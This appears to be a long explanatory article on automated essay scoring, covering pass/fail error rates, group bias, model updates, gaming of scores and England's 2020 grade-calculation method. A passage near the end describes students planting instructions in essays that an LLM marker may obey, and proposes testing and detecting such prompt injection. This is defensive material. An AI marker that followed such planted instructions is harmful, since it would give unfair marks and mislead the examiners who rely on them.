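Suppose two groups each have 1,000 students. In the first, human marks range from 6 to 10, with 200 students at each mark. In the second, they range from 10 to 14, again with 200 at each. The software makes the same errors in both groups. It matches the human mark exactly for 32% of students and comes within one mark for 79%, and QWK is practically the same. But about 180 students in the first group get the wrong result, and roughly half of those students wrongly fail, while only about 4 students in the second group get the wrong result.

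The figure for a student on 12 marks probably understates the risk. It assumes a normal distribution, in which very large errors are almost impossible, but real marking produces some for mundane reasons, such as the missing text in New Zealand. Human markers make them too. In Estonia's trial exams, one marker gave an essay 19 out of 27 and another gave it 0, though Karjus and colleagues say this may be an error in the data.

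### What a second examiner would do

A second examiner who marked the same scripts, and whose marks differed from the first examiner's by the same typical 1.2, would also fail 34% of the students whom the first examiner gave 8. The example treats every disagreement as the software's error, but the changed results alone would not show whether software or a person had done the second marking.

In a fairer model, each script has a correct mark, and both markers can miss it. If their errors are independent and equally large, a typical difference of 1.2 marks between them implies a typical error of 1.2 ÷ √2, or about 0.85 marks, for each marker.

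| Mark the work deserves | One marker fails the student | The average of both marks fails the student |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28% | 20% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | Almost never |

For a student who deserves exactly 8, the two markers would disagree about the result 40% of the time. Averaging their marks helps a lot for a student who deserves one mark above the line, but much less for a student exactly on it. No realistic amount of extra marking makes the result certain for a student who only just deserves to pass.

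The equal split is an assumption. A typical difference of 1.2 marks could also arise if the examiner's error were 1.1 and the software's less than 0.5, or the other way round. Comparing one person's marks with the software's can't show how the error is split. To find out, researchers need many people to mark the same essays.

### A French test with up to 55 markers per essay

In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) tested automated scoring on the *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF), a French test with versions used for purposes such as naturalisation and immigration to Canada. They trained several models on 27,683 exam essays, each marked by at least two people. They then tested the models on 961 new essays, sampled to resemble the test's real candidates and each marked by 9 to 55 people. They treated the markers' combined judgement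 of each essay as its correct CEFR level.

The best model combined measured features of the text with CamemBERT, a French language model fine-tuned on the essays. For comparison, two people were drawn at random from each essay's panel.

| | Correct level | Within one level | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 67% | 99% | 0.92 |
| First human marker | 59% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Second human marker | 65% | 96% | 0.89 |

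These results are the strongest support in this group of studies for letting software decide. The model beat a single trained marker, even though the comparison slightly favoured the markers, whose own marks had helped to set the panel's level. On the training collection, where the markers' own decisions set the correct level, people did better, scoring 75% against 60% for the same model. A test-maker that compares its engine with only one or two markers may therefore be underrating it.

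A third of the essays got the wrong level even though the QWK was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wilkens and colleagues warn about this mismatch.

For a university that requires B2, the errors that matter are those that cross the boundary between B1 and B2. Almost all of the model's errors were by one level, and six levels have five boundaries between them. If the errors were spread evenly, about 7 essays in 100 would land on the wrong side of any given boundary. The real share would be higher at a boundary where many candidates are close together. It would probably be lower for the certificate than for one essay, because a candidate writes three pieces and some of the errors cancel out.

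The models' mistakes also tended to be on essays that people found hard to place. Markers agreed with one another 78% of the time when four of the models all got the level right, compared with 63% when all four got it wrong. This is a problem for hybrid marking, because sending a doubtful essay to one more examiner replaces an unreliable automated level with a human one that is less reliable than usual. Two examiners would be better for those essays, and the TCF already uses two, with a third if they differ by more than one level.

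France Éducation international, which runs the test, has begun using an automated engine alongside human markers. Wilkens and colleagues support keeping the human markers, partly because they can spot off-topic answers, which the model can't detect. They also caution against interpreting the results as superhuman performance.

### Estonia's school-leaving essays

The French model learned from thousands of marked essays. An LLM that works only from a mark scheme can make quite different errors. The Estonian study described earlier, from January 2026, covered 781 Year 9 essays and 764 Year 12 essays. Karjus and colleagues ran the model nine times on each essay, once for each criterion in the mark scheme, and added the results to get a total out of 27. They compared this total with the average of two human marks.

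| Exam and model | Average bias | Average size of error | Total within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Year 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Year 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Year 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| Year 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Year 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Year 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

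The last column sets a more lenient standard than it seems to, because the researchers added up the lower human mark on each criterion to get the bottom of the range and the higher marks to get the top. If one examiner gives 3 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6.

The errors are too large for a pass/fail decision on one essay. o4-mini had no bias, but its marks still differed from the human average by a mean of 2.68. If its errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 3.4 marks, and a student two marks above the pass mark would fail about 23% of the time. GPT-4.1 must have marked nearly every Year 12 essay too high, because its average error was hardly bigger than its average bias. Adding an instruction not to be lenient in a second prompt reduced the bias only from 4.68 to 4.27.

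These models come from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Karjus and colleagues did not try to refine the prompts, and they call their results exploratory. The figures illustrate how different two models with similar average errors can be, but they are a poor guide to how well a current model would mark.

### Austria's German exam

Kubesch, Huber and Havas got much worse results in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (March 2026). They tested four open-weight models on 101 exams from 2023 and 2024. Anyone can download these models, and they are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Austrian grades run from 1, the best, to 5, a fail. In the best set-up, the model matched 32.8% of final grades, and with instructions alone it matched 20.8%. Picking one of the five grades at random would match 20%.

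For a pass/fail decision, which grades a model gives matters more than its match rate. Mixtral gave nearly every text a 3. Even Llama 3.3, the best of the four models, rarely gave a 1 or a 5 until the researchers showed it marked examples. A model that rarely gives the bottom grade fails almost nobody, so nearly all its errors let weak students pass. It could still have a decent match rate if few students in the cohort deserve to fail.

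The order of the marked examples also changed how harshly the model graded. Its grades were too harsh when the researchers showed it the examples from best to worst, and too generous when they reversed the order.

Some of the poor performance came from the data. The researchers had only scanned printouts, and the software that converted the scans to text introduced mistakes that the models sometimes treated as the student's. Only one person had marked each exam, so nobody knows how often a second examiner would have given the same grade. Kubesch and colleagues conclude that these models aren't accurate enough for real grading, which is fair, but they used small models and ran most tests only once.

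### Stronger models on university essays

The most recent models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The University of Cambridge and two other British universities tested them in the OpRaise project, which reported in May 2026. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays that 125 volunteers had submitted for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. According to *AI与人* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the project, the team varied the prompts and even gave the models full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks.

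ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment* reports that the models put essays in the same degree band as the human markers between 35% and 63% of the time, depending on the university. Cambridge's essays came from supervised exams and Manchester Metropolitan's from coursework, according to Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026), so the range shouldn't be read as a ranking of universities.

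The models gave every essay a middling mark, taking a few marks off one that people had given 75 and adding a few to one that people had given 50. The University of Cambridge reports that they were therefore least accurate at the boundaries that matter most, between a First and an Upper Second and between a pass and a fail. 张 adds that a model gave almost the same mark each time it saw an essay, so averaging several runs would not help.

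Suppose a model pulls marks towards the middle by halving each essay's distance from 60. British universities usually put the pass mark at 40 and a First at 70, so an essay that deserves 72 would get 66 and lose its First, while one that deserves 36 would get 48 and pass. Lowering both boundaries would help the student who lost the First, but the essay that should fail would still pass.

The university could instead move the boundaries separately, to 65 for a First and 50 for a pass, which is where the model puts essays that deserve 70 and 40. This removes the systematic part of the error, but the model's marks are still closer together than the marks the essays deserve. If the model also has a random error of 3 marks, an essay that deserves 74 misses a First about 25% of the time. Without the compression, it would miss 9% of the time.

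It is uncertain how much the pass/fail finding can support, because students who fail essays are probably less likely to volunteer them for research. The result for Firsts seems more reliable. It is also the best evidence here against letting a prompted LLM decide a degree class, because the models came from leading companies and the researchers gave them a lot of help. But a university choosing a system at the end of 2026 could use newer models.

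### "AI marks higher than people"

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported that AI tools typically award higher marks than people do and do not reliably reproduce human judgement. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), published two days earlier, went further and said that generative AI could not replace people in marking students' work.

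In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Smith, Shore, Francis and others had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four different prompts. They wanted to know whether students could use the marks to judge their own work, a low-stakes use. Fifty essays in one subject are enough to show a clear tendency to mark generously, but not to support a general claim about what AI can mark.

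Not every model marks too generously. In Estonia, both Gemini models marked Year 9 essays more harshly than people did, and the OpRaise models were harsh on the best essays. Generosity does harm in the use that Smith and colleagues had in mind, because a student may stop revising an essay that would fail, but in a formal exam it may be the easiest error to correct.

### High accuracy on an easier question

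Some published accuracy figures are far higher than these but need careful reading. In *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment*, Allkivi (2026) trained classifiers to place writing from Estonian language exams at CEFR levels from A2 to C1. The best classifier got 118 of 120 test essays right, about 98%.

In Estonia, candidates take a separate exam for each level, and Allkivi's main sample contained only essays that had earned at least 60% of the marks. The classifier's task was therefore to identify which exam a successful essay came from. An exam board needs to know whether a B1 candidate has passed the B1 exam, and this sample couldn't be used to test that because it included no failed essays.

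The different lengths required also make the exams easier to tell apart. A2 essays averaged 47 words and C1 essays 258. A classifier that used only syllable count and average word length reached 93% accuracy. Allkivi says that such counts would not carry over to less standardised writing, and recommends the tool for practice and as an aid to expert graders.

Siripol, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the consistency of automated CEFR analyzers*, tested tools that estimate the level of texts rather than of learners. They ran 20 short reading passages from a language-learning website, which had labelled ten B1 and ten B2, through six tools, five of which gave an overall level. On average, ChatGPT 3.5 rated the B1 passages B1, Pearson's tool rated them B2, and Text Inspector rated them above C1. Two of the tools rated the B2 passages slightly easier than the B1 ones.

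Pearson's tool varied the least between passages, and hardly at all, but it gave both sets the same average and so failed to distinguish them. The study provides no direct evidence about marking students' writing, its sample is tiny, and ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. It is still a good reason for a school not to paste a student's essay into a free CEFR checker and use the result for placement.

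### Which errors a new cut score can correct

An exam board can cancel a constant error by moving the pass mark, but not a random one. The table uses the earlier 16-mark task to show what happens if the board lowers the pass mark for automated marks from 8 to 7, first with software that is right on average and then with software that is one mark too harsh on average, with the same random error.

| | Human 7, software passes | Human 8, software fails | Human 9, software fails |
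|---|---|---|---|
| Right on average, pass mark 8 | 34% | 34% | 11% |
| Right on average, pass mark 7 | 66% | 11% | 2% |
| One mark harsh, pass mark 8 | 11% | 66% | 34% |
| One mark harsh, pass mark 7 | 34% | 34% | 11% |

With the harsh software, lowering the pass mark removes all of the extra errors, so the last row is the same as the first. When the software is right on average, lowering the pass mark only replaces wrong fails with wrong passes. An exam board may prefer that, for instance because a wrong fail sets a student back a year while a wrong pass does little harm. A university with 100 places can't make the same choice, since every applicant admitted by mistake displaces another.

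Random error is therefore a weak argument for a ban, because human markers make random errors too. It is a good argument for comparing software with the marking it would replace, which for the TCF means two examiners rather than one. It also supports a narrower rule that no single short piece of writing should decide a result, whoever marks it.

Constant leniency is an even weaker argument for a ban, provided that the exam board knows how lenient the software is on that exam. The board could easily get this wrong, as the Estonian results show. GPT-4.1 was 1.71 marks too generous in Year 9. If the board had also taken 1.71 marks off in Year 12, the results would still have been about 3 marks too high. Gemini 2.0 Flash was harsh in Year 9 and generous in Year 12, so applying its Year 9 correction in Year 12 would have raised marks that were already too high. This is another reason to test the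 software on every new exam, as Schneider and colleagues recommend.

### When the model changes

A correction also stops working if the software changes. Karjus and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the same Year 9 essays. GPT-4.1, the newer model, gave marks 1.25 higher, and its average error was slightly larger. On the 16-mark task, the equivalent shift would be about 0.74 marks. That would raise the chance of passing from 34% to 58% for a student whose human mark is 7, and lower the chance of failing from 34% to 15% for a student whose human mark is 8. Two students who did the same work could get different results because one sat the exam after an update.

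This single comparison between two old models can't show how large such shifts usually are, but it shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily match examiners more closely. A new model could also cause trouble without changing the average score, by giving weak essays lower scores and strong essays higher ones.

Test-makers can control most of this. They can use one fixed version for a whole exam, keep a set of essays marked by several people, and test every new version on that set before using it in a real exam. They should also count how many students change between pass and fail, since a small shift in the average may hide many changes in both directions. This is easier for an organisation that runs its own model than for one that rents access to another's, and Karjus and colleagues say that a controlled model would probably be preferable for real exams.

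Software updates are a better argument for a ban than random error or leniency. A regulator that approved an engine in March cannot be sure about the one in use in June unless the test-maker must report every change, including changes to the prompt. A teacher or small college that uses a public chatbot could not promise to report every change. But this argument supports a ban only on uncontrolled software, and a test-maker that keeps its engine at one version and repeats its tests of that engine has largely answered it.

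Even a fixed model can go out of date, because exams change. Allkivi took the combined classifier that generalised best, which was trained on exams from 2017 to 2020, and tested it on essays from 2010. Its average accuracy across the levels fell to about 80%, and it placed a third of the C1 essays at B2. In 2017 the exam had begun to require better-structured argument at C1, and the older essays used a narrower vocabulary. People had accepted those essays as C1 at the time, so relying on a classifier trained to the later standard would have denied many of their writers the certificate.

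## Whether the errors fall evenly and the score measures the right skill

An exam board may know how many students its software puts on the wrong side of the pass mark without knowing who they are. If most of them belong to one group, changing the pass mark won't fix the imbalance. The number of errors also doesn't show which features of the writing earned the marks. The software could agree closely with examiners by rewarding something that usually accompanies good writing, such as length, but that agreement would break down once students noticed and started writing longer answers.

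### How one group can lose while agreement stays high

Suppose 2,000 students, divided into a larger and a smaller group, take a writing test with a pass mark of 10. In both groups, human marks are spread evenly from 6 to 15. The software occasionally marks students in the larger group too high or too low, but it gives half of the smaller group one mark too few.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
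|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Same mark as the human marker | 1,620 | 100 | 1,720 |
| One mark too high | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| One mark too low | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Average error | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Human pass, software fail | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Human fail, software pass | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Exact agreement is 86%, no mark is off by more than one, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.99. But students in the smaller group are ten times as likely to be failed by mistake (5% compared with 0.5%), and none of them is passed by mistake.

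The simplest check is to subtract the average human mark from the average automated mark in each group. Researchers usually divide the result by the standard deviation of the marks to compare tests. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks widely accepted in the testing industry: a QWK of at least 0.7, an overall difference within 0.15 standard deviations, and a difference within 0.1 for any one group. The invented engine easily passes the first two but fails the third because the smaller group loses more than 0.15 standard deviations.

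### Comparing students of equal skill

Group averages can mislead when the groups differ in skill. If software pulls all marks towards the middle, the strongest group's average falls the most, even though equally good essays get the same mark. Researchers therefore also compare students from different groups who write equally well.

The obvious way is to pick students with the same human mark, but human marks contain some luck. Among students who got 10, those from a weaker group are more likely to have had a generous marker, and those from a stronger group a harsh one. A standard formula corrects for this:

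estimated true mark = group average + reliability × (human mark − group average)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in human marks that reflects real differences between essays. Suppose it is 0.8 and the two groups average 12 and 8. Two students, one from each group, who both got 10 then have estimated true marks of 10.4 and 9.6. A fair engine would give such students marks 0.8 apart on average, and a researcher who matched them by human mark would wrongly call it biased. The formula is for auditing an engine, and using it to mark students would be unfair because it would pull each student's mark towards her group's average.

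Zhang and colleagues had only one published mark per essay, which isn't enough to estimate reliability, so they couldn't compare students by true score.

Whether an engine looks fair can depend on the measure, so a company could make its engine look fair by reporting only the favourable kind. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared marks for English learners and other pupils on 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders. They tested whether English learners' marks had larger squared errors, whether they had larger absolute gaps from the human mark, and whether being an English learner still helped to predict the error once the human mark was known. PEG, a commercial engine that uses more than 800 text features, did worse for English learners on the first two measures but showed no significant difference on the third. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash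 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern.

The LLMs' gap on the third measure was small, explaining 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in total scores. Huang and Wilson also matched pupils by human mark, so if English learners scored lower on average, chance errors in the human marks may account for some of the gap.

### Writers with different first languages

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind, used Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 480 essays, to mark 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007. The essays were by English learners with 11 different first languages, with 1,100 essays for each language. ETS published only a low, medium or high band for each essay. The model's band matched ETS's for 78% of the essays and was two bands off for only two essays.

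Among essays that human raters had put in the same band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. It agreed with the raters on 86% of high-band essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. The mix of first languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of them, but the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers slightly high.

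Gayed gives two possible explanations, which the data can't separate. The model may be biased, or the European-language writers may have been better within each band, since a band covers several scores. A rough calculation suggests that both could be true. It assumes that human scores in each group follow a normal distribution that fits the group's share of low, medium and high essays, and that their reliability is 0.8. The last column shows the gap that even a fair marker would produce under these assumptions.

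| Human band | Gap in the model's scores (5-point scale) | Gap expected from a fair marker |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.20 |

On these assumptions, real differences explain half to two-thirds of the gap, and the rest looks like bias. If human scores were more reliable than 0.8, more of the gap would be unexplained. ETS could settle the question by releasing the original scores. Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers more than the three other groups in the study, so the pattern may not be limited to one model.

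Other studies have found no meaningful gap. Wilkens and colleagues checked their French models for differences by gender, language used and task. They found none on the 961 essays marked by large panels. On the training collection, they found small differences by language and task, but only among essays on which the human markers agreed weakly.

The amount of training data seems to affect whether automatic scoring of short science answers is biased. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on answers to 21 questions from California's Grade 8 science test, each worth up to 2 marks. They found no significant bias on questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, but were concerned about possible bias on questions with only 200.

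The result for 1,000 answers is weak evidence because that group had only five questions. With five, the test used to compare the human and automated gaps can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it couldn't have reached the 0.05 threshold however biased the software was. The size of the difference is better evidence. English learners typically trailed other students by 0.33 marks under human marking and 0.34 under software trained on the natural mix of students.

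A small gap can also occur when scoring is inaccurate, since an engine that gave every student the same mark would have no gap. On the questions with 200 answers, software trained only on English learners' answers cut the typical gap from 0.49 marks to 0.14, but its typical accuracy was only 54%.

### Race and dialect

In the 2024 ETS experiment described earlier, Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students on a six-point scale. According to The Hechinger Report, its scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. GPT-4o's average was about 0.9 points lower than the human average for White, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students (3.2 instead of 4.3).

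Asian American students had the highest human scores, and GPT-4o rarely gave high scores. It gave a perfect 6 to three essays, while human raters gave one to 732. If each extra point from human raters raised GPT-4o's score by only about two-thirds of a point, that compression alone would produce all of Asian American students' additional loss. But it should also have made Black students lose less than white students, who scored higher on other essays from the same collection, and the two groups lost about the same. So compression is probably only part of the explanation.

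Later work at ETS found the opposite bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model separately on each of seven essay questions from the same collection. These models tended to favour Asian and Pacific Islander students, and adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data reduced the advantage on all seven questions. Each question's test sample contained only 15 to 43 students from this group. If human and automated marks correlate at 0.8, the margin of error for 15 students is about 0.3 standard deviations, three times the benchmark for a group, so the consistency across questions is more convincing than any single result.

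Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, then trained the same kind of model on all seven questions together. It scored every group slightly too high, by 0.146 standard deviations for white students, 0.163 for Asian students and 0.178 for a mixed category of other students, so the groups hardly differed. The combined model was trained on 10,875 essays, compared with at most 1,447 for each separate model, which may be why the earlier advantage disappeared.

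These three results concern students from overlapping groups writing for the same collection, but each points in a different direction. They do not support a general claim that "AI" favours or penalises Asian American writers, so a school would have to test the particular engine it bought.

In other experiments, researchers told the model who had supposedly written the essay. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a 2025 review, describes how Warr gave the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different descriptions of the student, and the scores changed with race, class and type of school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a similar result, in which ChatGPT scored one third-grade essay higher when the prompt said a White student had written it than when it said a Black student had. A single essay can't show how common this is. An exam board can easily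 prevent this kind of bias by telling the software nothing about the student.

The writing itself can still give clues about the writer. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how these clues affect grades by changing the style of answers while keeping their content the same. LLMs marked essays down for grammar errors, informal language and non-native phrasing. The standardised effects ranged from 0.64 to 4.25, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Whether these deductions are a fault depends on the exam. An English test is supposed to measure grammar, but a history exam with stated criteria that cover only knowledge and argument is not.

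Marking errors may also fall unevenly across dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred to continue a text in standard American English even when the text so far was in African American English. The study didn't involve marking, and a model that prefers one variety when writing may not penalise the other when marking. The finding still gives an exam board a reason to check, for example by having people translate answers between the two varieties and seeing whether the marks change.

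### Accent and disability

In a speaking test, software may have to recognise the words before it can judge them, which adds another possible source of error. Guo and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' speech recognition worked best for native pronunciation and had trouble with other speakers. If software mishears a correct word, the speaker may lose marks for vocabulary or content as well as pronunciation. A test-maker could isolate the problem by having people with different accents, all of whom human listeners understand easily, read the same answers aloud. Any gap in their content marks would then come from the software.

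For students with disabilities, the test-maker first has to decide what the mark should cover. A student with dyslexia may argue well but misspell many words. If her exam board has agreed not to count spelling, the software has to ignore it too, but a neural network has no visible weight for spelling that someone could set to zero. These students are also hard to study, because a single exam may have few of them, and an average over people with dyslexia, impaired vision and motor difficulties could hide a serious problem for people with one of these conditions.

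### Which qualities earn the marks

Software that gives separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and argument may not have judged each one separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested this in 25 language models in *Inside the Scorer*. They took 26 good answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English and had another model make each answer worse on one criterion at a time. Two trained raters confirmed which criterion was affected.

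The researchers then compared a model's internal activity on the original and damaged answers. For grammar, they averaged the differences to get a "direction", a pattern of numbers they could add to the model's activity while it marked. If the model judged grammar separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the mark of a grammar-damaged answer more than adding the vocabulary direction would.

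Across all the comparisons, adding the matching direction raised the mark by only 0.007 points more than adding a mismatched one, about 2% of the total effect. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest influence on marks in general, while the direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. The models represented several criteria separately, at least for longer answers, but seemed to use them as one shared control.

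If the models that test-makers use work the same way, a student who gets 4 for grammar and 3 for vocabulary would learn little from the difference. They may well not, because the models tested were small and had no training in following instructions or marking, and their scores typically correlated with human ones at only 0.41. Huang and colleagues note that human raters also let a general impression affect separate marks, and they couldn't tell whether the models had reproduced that habit. But New Zealand's software, which was trained for marking, also gave nearly the same mark for content, language and structure.

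*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested open models on essays marked with one overall mark (a holistic rubric) or several (an analytic rubric). The best model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. When its prompt simply named the qualities to mark, it marked English learners' essays, on a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 1.04 points lower than people did for grammar but only 0.12 lower for cohesion.

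The "bias" in this study means that the model marked everyone too severely, not that it treated groups differently. Kucia and colleagues suggest correcting it with a small set of human-marked essays, since as few as five were often enough to detect it. But QWK for grammar was only 0.20, so the model's scores often differed from people's on whose grammar was better, and correcting the average would not fix that.

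A test-maker can also check what a model rewards by damaging essays and marking them again, as described earlier. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) pairs this check with trivial changes. Ten random typos should hardly affect a mark for overall quality, while serious damage should lower it. The paper's example of serious damage includes 50 typos, which mainly tests whether the software notices spelling. For a history essay, it would be more useful to remove the evidence or contradict the conclusion without changing the spelling.

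### Nonsense, padding and hidden instructions

Older engines could give good marks to text that deserved none, such as shuffled words and complex nonsense (Lottridge and colleagues, 2023). According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that ETS's e-rater inflated TOEFL essay scores for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. A possible reason is that some had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human markers could easily see were off topic. If so, the group difference and the weakness in what the score measured had the same cause.

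A more recent engine, trained by Zhang and colleagues, shows a milder version of this problem. It gave 3 out of 6 to a pupil's essay about driverless cars that a person gave 1. The words that most influenced the model included "driverless" and "car", which were both in the question. The method used to identify these words doesn't show why they mattered, so it can't prove that repeating the question earned the extra marks.

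Padding is harder to judge, because good writers often have more to say. Kucia and colleagues found that on American school essays with a single overall mark, length correlated with human marks at 0.71 and with Llama's at 0.47. On the English learners' essays, length correlated more strongly with Llama's marks (0.33) than with human marks (0.18). *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* reports no preference for longer answers or for answers that GPT had written. These results are encouraging, but they come from answers that students and models wrote in the ordinary way. A proper test would add empty sentences to an essay and check that its mark did not rise.

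Unlike a feature-based engine, an LLM may also treat a sentence in a student's answer as an instruction to the marker, because it receives both the answer and the mark scheme as text. A human examiner would see such a sentence and report it. Test-makers can plant harmless instructions in essays whose marks they know and see whether the marks change. They also need a tool to detect real attempts, and it should not be vulnerable to the same instructions. Dong and Darr raised this concern about the LLM that screens New Zealand's essays.

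The software needs to pass such a test more than once, because students have a strong incentive to find new tricks, and a successful one can spread to thousands of candidates before the next exam. This makes random human checks more valuable than the overall agreement rate suggests, since people can notice a trick the software wasn't designed to detect.

### What students write and teachers teach

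Students may change how they write even if they don't intend to cheat. *A Latent Dirichlet Allocation approach to understanding students’ perceptions* analysed pupils' comments on MI Write, a program that marks school writing. About 16% of the comments were mainly about fairer scoring. One pupil complained that the software marked down characters' names, and another that it counted properly cited evidence as plagiarism.

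A pupil who believes this has a reason to give characters ordinary names and to quote less. Quoting less would be a loss, because teachers want pupils to support an argument with evidence. But the comments show only what pupils believed about the software, not whether anyone wrote differently as a result.

The trade in memorised templates, described earlier, is better evidence that people adapt to a test, and memorising them takes time that candidates could use to learn English. Templates are also sold for human-marked tests, so automated marking can't be the only cause, though it may make the problem worse if candidates think software is easier to fool.

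Teachers in ordinary schools face a similar temptation. If software rewards accurate spelling and a familiar structure but barely responds to the quality of an argument, a teacher under pressure to raise results would sensibly spend more time on the first two. Marks could then rise while argument got worse. To test this, researchers could follow schools that adopt automated marking in different years. People would need to mark samples of pupils' writing from before and after adoption, without knowing which was which, and pay particular attention to qualities that the software measures badly.

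### Human markers have the same faults

Supporters of automated marking can fairly reply that examiners are not neutral either. In the American essays, people's marks were more closely related to essay length than the model's were. Examiners may also favour neat handwriting, which can't affect software that reads typed text. Even trained markers can differ in how they treat a group. On the 57 essays that two people marked for Huang and Wilson, the two markers' scores for the development of ideas differed significantly more for English learners than for other students.

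Human marks also differ between racial groups, and it is hard to say why. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* found such differences even though the human raters had received training against bias. According to the report, the differences may reflect real inequalities in American schooling, not only the raters' prejudice.

This reply also weakens some of the evidence for the software. Most of the studies above count an engine as fair if the gaps between groups in its scores match those in human marks. Guo and colleagues cite Wilson and Huang (2024), who found that an automated system showed no bias of its own against English learners but reproduced the bias in human scoring. Such an engine would pass the usual check and still score those pupils unfairly.

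One practical advantage of software is that its bias is easier to find than an examiner's, provided that someone outside the company can test for it. A test-maker can change a single feature in thousands of essays, such as the dialect or the number of misspellings, and have the same engine mark both versions independently. Examiners would recognise many of the essays and tire long before the end.

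## Estimates that predict a student's result from other data

Essay-marking software assesses a student's own work, but other estimates infer the student's level from different data. In 2020 England calculated grades for a whole year group largely from their schools' past results. Some American schools use a short diagnostic test to help decide whether a child of eight or nine repeats a year, and a few university departments have scored applicants by how closely they resemble people admitted before.

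Exams involve inference too, since three essays are a small sample of what a student knows about history. But a student can raise her essay mark by writing a better essay, while she can't change the results other pupils at her school got two years earlier. An estimate based on those results can be accurate for a large group and still be a poor basis for a decision about one student in it.

### England's cancelled exams

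On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Five days later the government said that exam boards would calculate grades instead and keep their distribution similar to other years'. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, along with the student's place in a rank order. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that people are better at judging which student is stronger than exactly how strong a student is.

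The teachers' grades were generous. If exam boards had issued them unchanged, the share of A-level grades at A* would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Each prediction may have been reasonable, but in a normal year some students have a bad day, so the grades were too high overall. Some schools had also been more generous than others, and their students would have gained at other students' expense.

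Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' ranking of students but replaced the teachers' grades, except in small classes. Its model predicted how many of each grade a school would have got in a subject, and exam boards gave those grades to students in rank order.

### One class, step by step

Ofqual illustrates the method with an A-level class of 35. Over the previous three years, 89 students at the school took the subject. Six got an A* and four got a U, which is a fail.

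The exam board first checks whether this year's class is stronger than earlier ones, using the students' GCSE results from age 16. In Ofqual's example, 36.1% of students nationally in the top tenth by GCSE results went on to get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. The board applies these national rates to the school's earlier students and then to this year's, and the difference shows how much better or worse the class should do. Only 31 of the 35 students have GCSE results on file, so the board uses 31/35, or 89%, of the difference:

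predicted share = past share + 0.89 × (share expected from this year's GCSEs − share expected from earlier students' GCSEs)

| Grade or better | Past share | Expected, earlier students | Expected, this year | Predicted share | Ranks that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 9–17 |
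| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 18–28 |
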